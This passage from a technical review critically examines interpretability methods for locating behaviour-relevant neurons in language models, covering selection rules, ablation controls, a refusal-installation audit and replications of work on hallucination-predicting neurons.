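| English set | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Random, size of English set | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, size of Vietnamese set | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese set | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, size of Chinese set | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

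*CRANE* gives each row a score from 0 to 1, the harmonic mean of two fractions. The first is the share of the target language's accuracy that was lost, and the second is that loss divided by the sum of itself and the largest loss in another language. For the Vietnamese set, the model lost 14.9 of 37.2 points in Vietnamese, so the first fraction is 0.40. Its largest loss in another language was 10.6 points, so the second is $14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6)$, or 0.58. The score is therefore 0.47, compared with 0.06 for the random set. The English set scores 0.33, compared with 0.13 for random neurons. LAPE's sets score at most 0.03 in any language.

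The Chinese set fails this test. It scores 0.08, against 0.15 for random neurons, and removing it lowered Chinese accuracy less than removing random neurons did.

Even the successful sets look less specific after correcting for guessing. All three tests have four options, so guessing should score 25%. Removing the English set eliminated 53% of the model's margin above chance in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese, so by this measure the "English" neurons mattered least for English. Removing the Vietnamese set eliminated the whole margin in Vietnamese, but also half the margin in English and two-thirds in Chinese. *CRANE* clearly finds neurons that matter more than random ones, but many of them seem to be general-purpose.

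### Choosing neurons from different layers

With a discounted score for every neuron, the researcher still has to decide how neurons from different layers compete. There are four common rules:

- A **global top-k** pools all the layers and takes the $k$ highest scores.
- An **equal quota** takes the same number or share from every layer. For example, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, who adapt models to small devices, take the 40% most active neurons in each layer.
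- **Ranks within a layer** replace each score with its percentile among the neurons of the same layer, before any pooling.
- A **z-score threshold** takes every neuron whose score is unusually high for its layer. *NeST* applies one to the weights of a classifier trained on each layer's activations.

The z-score is the neuron's distance from its layer's average, in standard deviations:

$$z_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

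Suppose layer 5 has five neurons with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and layer 25 has five with scores ten times as high: 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Rule | Selected from layer 5 | Selected from layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Global top 4 | None | 9, 5, 3, 2 |
| Two per layer | 0.9, 0.5 | 9, 5 |
| Top 40% by rank within the layer | 0.9, 0.5 | 9, 5 |
| z-score above 1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The global ranking would place even the weakest neuron in layer 25 above the strongest in layer 5. Whether this is a mistake depends on the score. An attribution score estimates the change in one target metric, so a neuron with ten times the score has ten times the estimated effect and should rank higher, whatever its layer. An activation score may be ten times as high just because activations in that layer are larger. The global ranking then mostly reflects scale, and comparing neurons within layers works better.

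An equal quota fixes the number of neurons from each layer in advance, so these counts contain no information about where the behaviour lies. If a researcher takes 14 neurons from each of 32 layers, a chart of the counts will be flat even if the behaviour depends on a single layer, because the method still takes the 14 highest-scoring neurons from each of the other 31.

The same problem can arise less visibly when a method pools percentiles computed within each layer. These have the same spread in every layer, so taking the top 1% of the pool amounts to an equal quota per layer. Subtracting a general score changes the counts, but not in a way that locates the behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a layer in which the behaviour and general rankings are identical has no score above 0.5, while scores approach 1 in a layer whose top neurons for the behaviour are at the bottom of the general ranking.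 The pooled list will then come mostly from layers where the two rankings disagree, even if the behaviour depends more on other layers. The method of Wei and colleagues has the same property because it takes an equal share of weights from every matrix row before subtracting.

The selection rule may also help explain why two studies disagree about where general-purpose neurons are. Ji and colleagues first take the same share of every matrix, and they found keystone neurons spread fairly evenly through the layers of Llama 3. Qin and colleagues rank all neurons together, and they found critical neurons concentrated in the outer layers. The studies also count different units, so the selection rule is probably only part of the reason.

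A z-score threshold lets the number of selected neurons vary between layers, but that number still doesn't measure how much a layer contributes. For example, two layers might each have 100 neurons that score either 1 or 0. In the first layer, 10 neurons score 1, which gives a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a z-score of 3.0 for each of the 10. In the second, 30 neurons score 1. The extra high scores raise the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 0.46, so each of the 30 has a z-score of only 1.5. A threshold of 2 selects all 10 from the first layer and none from the second.

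To locate a behaviour, the researcher should therefore rank neurons by attribution score across all layers, add up the scores in each layer, or intervene on one layer at a time. An equal quota for each layer can still help in other ways, such as ensuring that a shortlist includes early neurons whose effects the score underestimates.

### Choosing the size of the set

Few studies have a theoretical reason for taking 0.1% of neurons instead of 1%. The usual solution is a sweep, which tries several sizes and compares the results. It needs three separate sets of prompts:

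1. Score and rank the neurons on one set of prompts.
2. On another set, intervene on the top 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 neurons in turn. Each time, measure the behaviour and the comparison tasks, and repeat the intervention on random neurons.
3. Choose the smallest size that produces most of the effect while keeping the damage to other tasks below a limit fixed in advance. If the score includes a penalty, choose $\lambda$ here too.
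4. Run the chosen set once on the remaining prompts, and report that result.

The last set of prompts has to stay separate because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. Suppose 36 combinations of size and penalty all produce refusals exactly half the time, and the researcher tests each on a different 100 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest of the 36 will be about 61% on average. Reusing prompts across combinations makes the errors more alike, which reduces this upward bias but does not remove it. Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations and appear to have picked the best using the same refusal rates they report, although with 500 prompts per rate the bias should be no more than about 5 points.

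Onami and colleagues tried lists of three sizes. Removing the top 1% of rows for any task brought accuracy on all seven tasks close to zero. At 0.3%, five of the models had at least one task whose list harmed only that task. They settled on 0.5% because task-specific effects were clearest there, so the effects they report at that size are partly a result of the choice. Most of the rows in the lists may also be unnecessary. Accuracy on a task fell clearly after they removed somewhere between the top 100 and the top 1,000 rows, while the full lists for most models contain more than 5,000.

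Larger sets also do more damage whatever they contain. Ji and colleagues removed increasing numbers of random units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Random units removed | General knowledge | Competition mathematics | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| 1,408 | 70.5% | 47.8% | 53.7% |
| 8,576 | 57.9% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| 14,272 | 49.7% | 13.0% | 29.9% |
| 43,136 | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
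| 144,064 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing up to about 1,400 random units has almost no effect, so a large effect from removing a candidate set of that size is easy to interpret. Removing 8,576 random units lowers the model's mathematics score by more than half but its general-knowledge score by less than a fifth. A candidate set of this size could therefore look specific to mathematics only because mathematics is easier to disrupt.

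## Testing the selected neurons by intervention

When researchers intervene on the candidate neurons, the result depends partly on what they put in place of the original activations.

### Choosing a replacement value

The simplest replacement value is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt. The activation carries almost no information about the prompt, but throughout training the later layers received about five times the neuron's output vector. Setting the activation to zero removes that vector and could damage any behaviour, while setting it to 5 changes almost nothing.

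Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes only the information that varies across the prompts used for the average, so the effect depends on which prompts are chosen. If a researcher averages a refusal neuron over harmful prompts only, the average will be about as high as the original activation, and the model will probably still refuse. Averaging over harmless prompts instead removes the neuron's extra activation on harmful prompts.

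Replacing an activation with its average can also produce an unnatural value. A gated neuron with an activation of +6 on half the prompts and −6 on the rest has an average of zero, a value it never takes. Patching from another run copies activations from a single real prompt, usually the other half of a contrast pair, so the copied values have occurred together. However, they have never occurred with the remaining activations of the prompt being patched.

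*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance, so if the behaviour still disappears, a badly chosen constant is not the reason.

The replacement value also affects how many components a behaviour seems to need. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reduced a model to the components that one task needs. The task needed more components when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages, probably because zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

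Researchers can also scale an activation, for example by 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and check whether the behaviour changes steadily. An effect that appears only at ten times the usual activation is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

These changes to activations don't show where the model computes a result. A neuron in layer 20 may only pass on a result from layer 10, but patching that neuron will still change the behaviour. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore intervenes on weights to find the parameters that implement a capability.

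### What each intervention can show

| Intervention | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Set the candidates to zero or an average | The behaviour weakens | Necessity |
| Give the candidates their activations from a matched prompt without the behaviour | The behaviour weakens | Necessity, for whatever differs between the two prompts |
| Amplify the candidates, or copy in activations from a prompt with the behaviour | The behaviour appears | Sufficiency to trigger it |
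| Replace every other neuron and leave the candidates alone | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency to sustain it |
| Any of these, while measuring other tasks | The other tasks barely change | Specificity |

Zeroing can also show sufficiency if the candidate neurons oppose the behaviour. For example, zeroing neurons that promote compliance may make a model refuse. This would show that zeroing them is sufficient to produce refusal and that they are necessary for compliance on the prompts tested.

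### Controls

Controls with random neurons need several draws, whether or not the neurons are layer-matched. Eswar and colleagues gave the weight rows of Llama-3.1-8B random scores, so the top and bottom 5% differed only by chance. Removing the bottom 5% raised perplexity from 10.6 to 5,647, while removing the top 5% raised it only to 101.

Researchers also need to test other tasks directly and not rely on perplexity alone, which stayed fairly normal when Qwen3-8B lost its keystone neurons.

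Varying the wording also helps. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that represent a particular person or thing, and checked whether the same neurons responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and other languages. For some entities, it found a few early-layer neurons through which the model seems to retrieve its knowledge of them, though the model may also retrieve it in other ways.

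Even with these controls, ablation can still put a model into states that never occurred in training, and its behaviour there may reveal little about what the removed neurons normally do. A model might stop refusing only because its later layers can't process the altered residual stream correctly. For image classifiers, some researchers remove the supposedly important inputs and then retrain the network so that it can adapt to the change. Retraining would be less useful for testing neurons, since the model could learn to produce the behaviour with other neurons.

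### Comparing seven scores by removal

Eswar and colleagues tested whether importance scores identify the weight rows that matter. They used 128 Wikipedia passages to rank all the rows in each of five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked rows in one copy of the model and the highest-ranked rows in another. If the score is good, the first copy should still work and the second should not.

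The comparison covers random scores, weight magnitude, Wanda, mean absolute activation, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and a ranking that combines the last two. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of its rows removed. "Stability" is the rank correlation between scores from 8 passages and scores from all 128.

| Score | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
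|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Weight magnitude | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Combined ranking | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

Mean activation ranked the rows almost the same way from 8 passages as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranked least important destroyed the model. So a stable ranking is not evidence that a score measures importance. Wanda and mean activation give stable rankings largely because weights don't depend on the text and typical activation sizes hardly do.

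Eswar and colleagues summarise each score by subtracting the first perplexity from the second. This "validity gap" is misleading when they remove 30% of rows, because differences between perplexities above 128,000, the level of uniform guessing, mean little. By this measure relevance propagation is the best score, although removing its lowest-ranked rows did about eight times as much damage as removing the lowest-ranked rows from integrated gradients. They also report that Wanda ranks rows in the wrong order in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. This is true at 30%, but both copies of each model are useless by then. At 5% and 10%, Wanda's order is correct in both models, since removing the highest-ranked rows does more damage.

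The number of rows removed matters in Gemma-3-12B as well. Removing the 10% of rows with the lowest Wanda or mean activation scores left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. Wanda and mean activation failed badly only when Eswar and colleagues removed more rows. Gemma 3 also accepts images, so some of the rows that were harmless to remove may belong to parts of the model that aren't used for text.

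Another control shows how much of the result comes from the choice of layers. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as relevance propagation had, but chose them at random within the layer. Perplexity was 459 in Llama-3.1-8B and 649 in Qwen3-8B, lower than the 830 and 724, respectively, from removing the rows relevance propagation selected. Relevance propagation's advantage over random removal in this test therefore seems to come entirely from how it spreads the rows across layers. With integrated gradients, the selection within layers also helped. Removing its rows gave a perplexity of 98 in Llama, compared with 1,301 for random rows in the same layers.

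This casts some doubt on the comparison with activation scores, because a single ranking across all layers puts those scores at a disadvantage. Mean activation might do better if it were used to select the same number of rows in each layer as integrated gradients.

### Installing refusal

The second part of the audit tests whether the scores can find rows for a particular behaviour. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that promote compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, and penalised rows that matter for ordinary text. They then zeroed the top rows to make the model refuse. These are compliance rows more than refusal rows, since the model refuses when they are zeroed.

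The study used 64 pairs of prompts to score the rows and tested each edit on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that were based on relevance propagation. The control column gives the average for three layer-matched random sets.

| Harm category | Rows zeroed | Refusal of harmful prompts | Refusal with control rows | Refusal of harmless prompts that sound dangerous | School mathematics | General knowledge |
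|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | 2.4–48.8% | – | 30% | 51.0% | 68.0% |
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 78% | 29.2% | 60.5% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 88% | 18.8% | 59.9% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 68% | 22.7% | 62.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 62% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 68% | 0% | 23.1% |

The edits for hate and crime make the model refuse, with the side effects described earlier. The medical and legal edits damage the model so badly that its general-knowledge score falls below the 25% expected from guessing, and its perplexity rises to 40 and 50.

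Eswar and colleagues attribute this collapse to the harm category. They argue that few rows distinguish harmful from harmless medical and legal prompts, so the edit has to remove many more rows to make the model refuse. But with integrated gradients, removing only 1% of the rows produced refusal rates of 57.6% and 54.0% in these two categories. General knowledge scores fell by 9 and 19 points and perplexity stayed at 13, though mathematics scores still fell to 18% and 6%. The scoring method therefore seems responsible for much of the collapse.

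The largest gap between selected and control rows is in the medical category, 76.8% against 0.3%, but it is probably the least informative. Removing a random 10% of rows from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised its perplexity above 20,000. A model in that state can't write a refusal, so the low control rate is expected. Eswar and colleagues scored these controls only on how often they refused harmful prompts.

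A milder version of the problem affects the other categories. In a separate test, zeroing a random 2% of rows reduced the model's mathematics score to zero and its general-knowledge score by 43 points. Zeroing the rows selected for hate or crime reduced these scores far less. The control for hate also refused less often than the unedited model, which refused 48.8% of the hate prompts. The penalty discourages selecting rows that ordinary text depends on, but the random rows are drawn without it. A fairer control would draw random rows that are as unimportant for ordinary text as the selected ones.

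Another comparison in the audit partly fills this gap. For hate, 0.5% of rows were removed using either integrated gradients or mean activation to select them. In both cases, perplexity was 13 and general knowledge fell by about 6 points. Refusal rose to 84.4% with integrated gradients but fell to 12.4% with mean activation. The choice of rows therefore matters, since general damage of this size doesn't by itself make the model refuse.

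Eswar and colleagues give four reasons to think unfamiliar internal states do not explain their results. They compare removals of equal size, random rankings show no consistent gap, layer-matched controls do not install refusal, and the edited models keep their other abilities. The last reason is the strongest where it applies. After the hate edit, the model refused 82% of harmful prompts and only 0.4% of the matched harmless ones, which a generally broken model would be unlikely to do. But this reason does not cover the medical and legal edits based on relevance propagation.

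Integrated gradients installed more refusal than the other attribution method in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but each method did better in five comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

### Why two different lists both work

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both installed refusal, although they selected very different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was 3–6% in every model and harm category, compared with 0.5% by chance. Because Jaccard divides by the number of distinct rows across both lists, about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows on one list also appear on the other.

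A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose 200 rows each lower the refusal margin by 0.1, and everything else in the model raises it by 15. The margin is then 15 − 20 = −5, so the model complies. Zeroing any 60 of the 200 rows raises the margin to +1, and the model refuses. One method could pick the first 60 rows and another the last 60, and both edits would work even though the lists don't overlap. Zeroing 60 rows from elsewhere in the model would do nothing, so both lists would also beat a random control. Removing any single row would change the margin by only 0.1.

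Disjoint sets can also work if they interrupt the same process at different points. In Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of the top rows for hate found by relevance propagation were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those found by integrated gradients were in the first third. If early rows pass a signal to later ones, removing either group could stop the signal.

Eswar and colleagues favour another explanation: refusal depends on several independent directions in the residual stream, which lets many different edits trigger it. They call this a redundant subspace. All three explanations fit the results. Removing half of each list at the same time would help distinguish them. If the additive model is right, this should work about as well as removing one full list.

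The successful edits may also have more in common than the overlap suggests. Eswar and colleagues measured overlap on the top 1% of rows, but for hate in Llama-3.1-8B their edits removed 2% with relevance propagation and 0.5% with integrated gradients. The few shared rows might also account for most of the edits' effect. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then each list without them, would test this. Eswar and colleagues report such splits for perplexity but not for refusal.

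In at least one case, the selected rows depended more on the method than on the type of harm. In Qwen3-8B, the top rows that relevance propagation chose for hate and for crime had a Jaccard overlap of 44.5%, but the top rows that relevance propagation and integrated gradients chose for hate had an overlap of only 4.9%. Two researchers using different methods could easily each conclude that they had found "the" refusal neurons, even though their sets were mostly different, and each set might pass its tests of sufficiency and specificity.

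A researcher claiming that a set of neurons is the unique mechanism for a behaviour would need to show that removing the set eliminates the behaviour and that removing any other set of similar size does not. Testing every alternative is impossible, but repeating the search with the first set excluded is a reasonable start. If the second search finds a set whose removal also eliminates the behaviour, the first set was not unique.

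### Planting the answer in advance

Intervention shows what the selected neurons do, but not how many relevant neurons the search missed. Researchers can count the missed neurons if they first store the information in neurons they choose. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this with GPT-2 and Pythia models in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*

They took 156 sentences defining things, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the model's neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then ran five search methods on the model and counted how many of the chosen neurons each one found.

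Two of the methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while the model still recites the sentence. Hard Concrete also pushes each neuron's mask value towards 0 or 1. A third, Zero-Out, removes neurons one at a time and measures the exact effect of each removal. The table shows the share of planted neurons found when the planted set and the list each contained 0.1% of neurons.

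| Method | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Pythia, 2.8B | Pythia, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Zero-Out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activation × output vector length | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

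All the methods did far better than chance, but even the best missed about half the planted neurons in most models. Longer lists contained more of the planted neurons but also more false positives. In the largest Pythia model, a Hard Concrete list of 0.5% of the neurons contained 82.3% of the planted ones, but about five in six neurons on the list were not planted.

Zero-Out did poorly in the larger models even though it measures each neuron's effect exactly, probably because of redundancy. The learned masks switch off many neurons together, so they can detect joint effects.

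The test has some limits. Training may have left some of the planted vectors almost unchanged, in which case a method was right not to select them. It may also have lengthened others, which would favour the score that multiplies activation by length. The test also differs from ordinary training, which doesn't confine a fact to a random set of neurons.

For this reason, Chang and colleagues also tested text that the models had memorised naturally. They removed each method's top neurons for one passage and checked whether the model could still recite that passage and others. Removing the top 0.5% of neurons as ranked by Hard Concrete made Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average, but it also damaged recall of other passages, so the neurons were not specific to one text. The five methods ranked in the same order overall as in the planted test, which suggests that the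 planted test is a useful guide to how the methods perform on naturally memorised text.

Newer tests use models built around known algorithms. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 such models, all small transformers. For most of them, software first converts a program into transformer weights. A new transformer is then trained to carry out the same steps in the same components, with weights that look more like those of an ordinary trained model.

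On these models, a search that removes connections one at a time did much better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask. A method based on integrated gradients did about as well as the search. Learned masks were the best methods for planted sentences but did worse than the alternatives here, so success on one kind of planted answer does not guarantee success on another. *InterpBench* also defines its circuits by larger components, such as attention heads, so it cannot test a ranking of individual neurons.

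*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend the collection with 30 more programs, but only 8 of the resulting models passed a check for whether they reproduced the intended computation. It also notes that there is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real language model. Researchers studying refusal in Llama therefore have no verified circuit to check a list of neurons against.

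## A worked case: neurons that predict hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons predict when the model will hallucinate (give a fluent but false answer). Within a year, several other groups had retested the claim or built on it.

### From questions to scores

Gao and colleagues had the model answer questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, ten times each with random sampling. They kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and dropped those where it declined to answer. This left 1,000 questions of each kind, with few answers that were right or wrong by luck.

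The questions do not form matched contrast pairs, however. Those that a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure subjects than those it always gets right, so neurons that respond to unfamiliar names could separate the two groups without contributing to the false answers.

GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that state the answer, since words like "The answer is" contain no fact. For every neuron, Gao and colleagues computed a score called CETT at each token:

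$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert d_j\rVert_2}{\lVert \text{MLP}(x)\rVert_2}$$

A neuron's CETT is the size of its output relative to the output of its whole MLP block. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5.7 and an output vector of length 0.5 produces an output of length 2.85. If the block's output has length 57, the neuron's CETT is 2.85 / 57, or 0.05. The scores in a layer don't add up to 1, because the outputs of different neurons partly cancel.

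The name comes from *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), where it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and describes a group of neurons. The researchers wanted to find out how many neurons a model could skip, so they added up the outputs of the weakest neurons in a layer and divided the length of that sum by the length of the layer's full output. In LLaMA-2 7B, the ratio for the weakest 70% was only 0.2.

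CETT shares the weaknesses of other scores based on output size, but Gao and colleagues use it as input to a classifier rather than ranking neurons by it directly. They average it separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens, and give the classifier both averages.

### L1 and L2 penalties

The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's score by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of hallucination. Only the answer tokens of false responses count as positive examples. Correct answers and all the surrounding tokens count as negative, which makes the classifier less likely to select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact.

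With hundreds of thousands of neurons and only a few thousand examples, a classifier could fit its training data perfectly by chance. A penalty on the weights makes this harder. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$ to the classifier's error, where $\theta_j$ is the weight of neuron $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_j\theta_j^2$ instead.

An L1 penalty increases as much for the first bit of weight on a neuron as for any later bit, so a neuron that barely improves the fit gets a weight of exactly zero. Nearly every neuron keeps a small weight under L2, because the penalty on very small weights is almost zero.

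The two penalties also distribute weight differently across similar neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same score and their weights must add up to 2. The L1 penalty is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 1, so the choice is arbitrary. The L2 penalty is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and 2 if each gets 1, so L2 leads to an even split. When two neurons are nearly identical, L1 tends to put the weight on whichever fits the training sample slightly better, and another sample may reverse the choice.

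Gao and colleagues used an L1 penalty and kept the neurons with positive weights, which they call H-Neurons. They chose the penalty's strength based on the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. Their method therefore favours neurons that can be suppressed without making the model's answers worse.

### The original results

On new TriviaQA responses, classifiers using the selected neurons identified hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 56–68% for random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and questions from web searches. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented entities, where accuracy was 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

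Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, following a misleading passage, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, or obeying a harmful instruction. Over-compliance generally rose with the factor. None of these tests measures how often a model invents facts in reply to an ordinary question. Gao and colleagues argue that the behaviours share a cause, a tendency to produce what the prompt asks for even if it is false, but concede that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination effectively.

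Their last claim is that the neurons arise in pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions. They applied each classifier, unchanged, to the base version of the same model and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Chance is 0.5, and the AUROC was well above that for all six models on three datasets. This is good evidence that the predictive signal predates instruction tuning, but it can't show that the neurons caused hallucinations in the base models.

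### Detection in the replications

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, which have 348,160 neurons each. They ran it separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (web-search questions). Their classifiers kept only two to nine neurons.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B, AUROC | MedGemma 4B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
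| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 0.612 |

The detection result clearly held overall, but only weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues also write that their margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ are larger than the original ones, but the two sets of margins aren't directly comparable, because theirs are AUROC above chance and Gao and colleagues' are accuracy above random neurons.

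Other results suggest that many neurons could be used to make the same prediction. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested one layer in each of four models on medical questions. The neurons that best separated true from false answers beat randomly chosen ones only in sets smaller than about 50. With about 300 neurons, the selected and random sets did equally well. In Llama 3.1, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe.

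Some of this success may have little to do with hallucination. The study pools four sets of questions on which the models' error rates ranged from 2% to 75%, so a classifier can do well by recognising which set a question came from. Meditron-7B's AUROC was 0.80 on the pooled questions, but only 0.61 and 0.58 when the two sets of exam questions were scored separately. Llama 3.1 still reached 0.86 and 0.79 on those sets, so its result is more convincing.

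In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) chose neurons using better-matched pairs, each with a true and a false answer about the same type of fact. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, random sets of neurons were again competitive with selected ones unless the sets were very small.

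It is less clear how well a classifier works outside its training questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six domains, including law, finance and code. Averaged over five models, AUROC was 0.783 when the classifiers were tested in their training domain and 0.563 when they were tested in other domains. But the paper counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged moral question or a missed bug. The classifiers may have failed to transfer partly because the tasks are so different.

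### Are these particular neurons special?

Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for any claim that a sparse classifier has located a behaviour. Three of them test the selection within one dataset. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B and the levels they treat as a warning.

| Diagnostic | Warning level | TriviaQA, 10 neurons | BioASQ, 8 neurons | NQ-Open, 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
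| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | Above 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap after resampling the training data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under L2 | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

19 of the 22 selected neurons closely track at least one neuron that the classifier left out. L1 selection is almost arbitrary in this situation, so the results in the other two rows are expected.

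The warning levels are rough, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge. Two sets of four neurons that share three have a Jaccard overlap of 3/5, or 0.6, so a set this small fails if a single neuron changes. The overlaps are far above chance, since two random sets of this size would almost never share a neuron. The correlation test lacks a comparison with random neurons. If most neurons in the model have a close partner, perhaps because many respond to answer length, 19 out of 22 is unremarkable.

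A fourth diagnostic compares the neuron sets from different datasets and models. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the NQ-Open classifier reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so two sets with no neurons in common can evidently detect much the same thing. This is the study's strongest evidence that the signal is redundant.

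The number of neurons selected also depends partly on the chosen strength of the L1 penalty. *Progress* (2026), from a separate replication on Gemma 3 4B that an independent project published on its website, compares penalties of different strengths. Weakening the penalty by a factor of three increased the number of neurons with positive weights from 38 to 219 and accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%. The neuron with the largest weight in the smaller set had an AUROC of only 0.590 by itself, while another neuron reached 0.703. The size of a neuron's L1 weight is therefore a poor measure of how informative the neuron is by itself.

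### The causal test

In the remaining diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues intervened on the selected neurons by setting them to zero or doubling them, and measured accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds. They used random neurons from the same layers as a control.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
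| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons | 48.2% | 50.4% |

They conclude that this confirms the original claim of causal control. The figures do not seem to support that.

Switching the neurons off made the model's answers less accurate. If the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen, or at least not fallen. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, and a drop in both directions looks more like slight damage to the model than like the effect of neurons that control truthfulness.

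The effect is also hard to distinguish from that of random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost, which leaves 1 point, or five questions in 500. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 compares suppression with no intervention, so it does not test whether selected neurons differ from random ones. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the effect that Cavus and colleagues attribute to the selected neurons.

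The result doesn't refute Gao and colleagues either. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose that with the neurons off, the model says "I don't know" to 30 questions it would otherwise have guessed, and that 12 of those guesses would have been right. Accuracy falls by 2.4 points, but the model also makes 18 fewer false statements, as the theory of over-compliance predicts. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened. The selected set may also mix two kinds of neurons, because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. A negative weight indicates that a neuron contributes more when the answer is correct, and suppressing such neurons could well lower accuracy.

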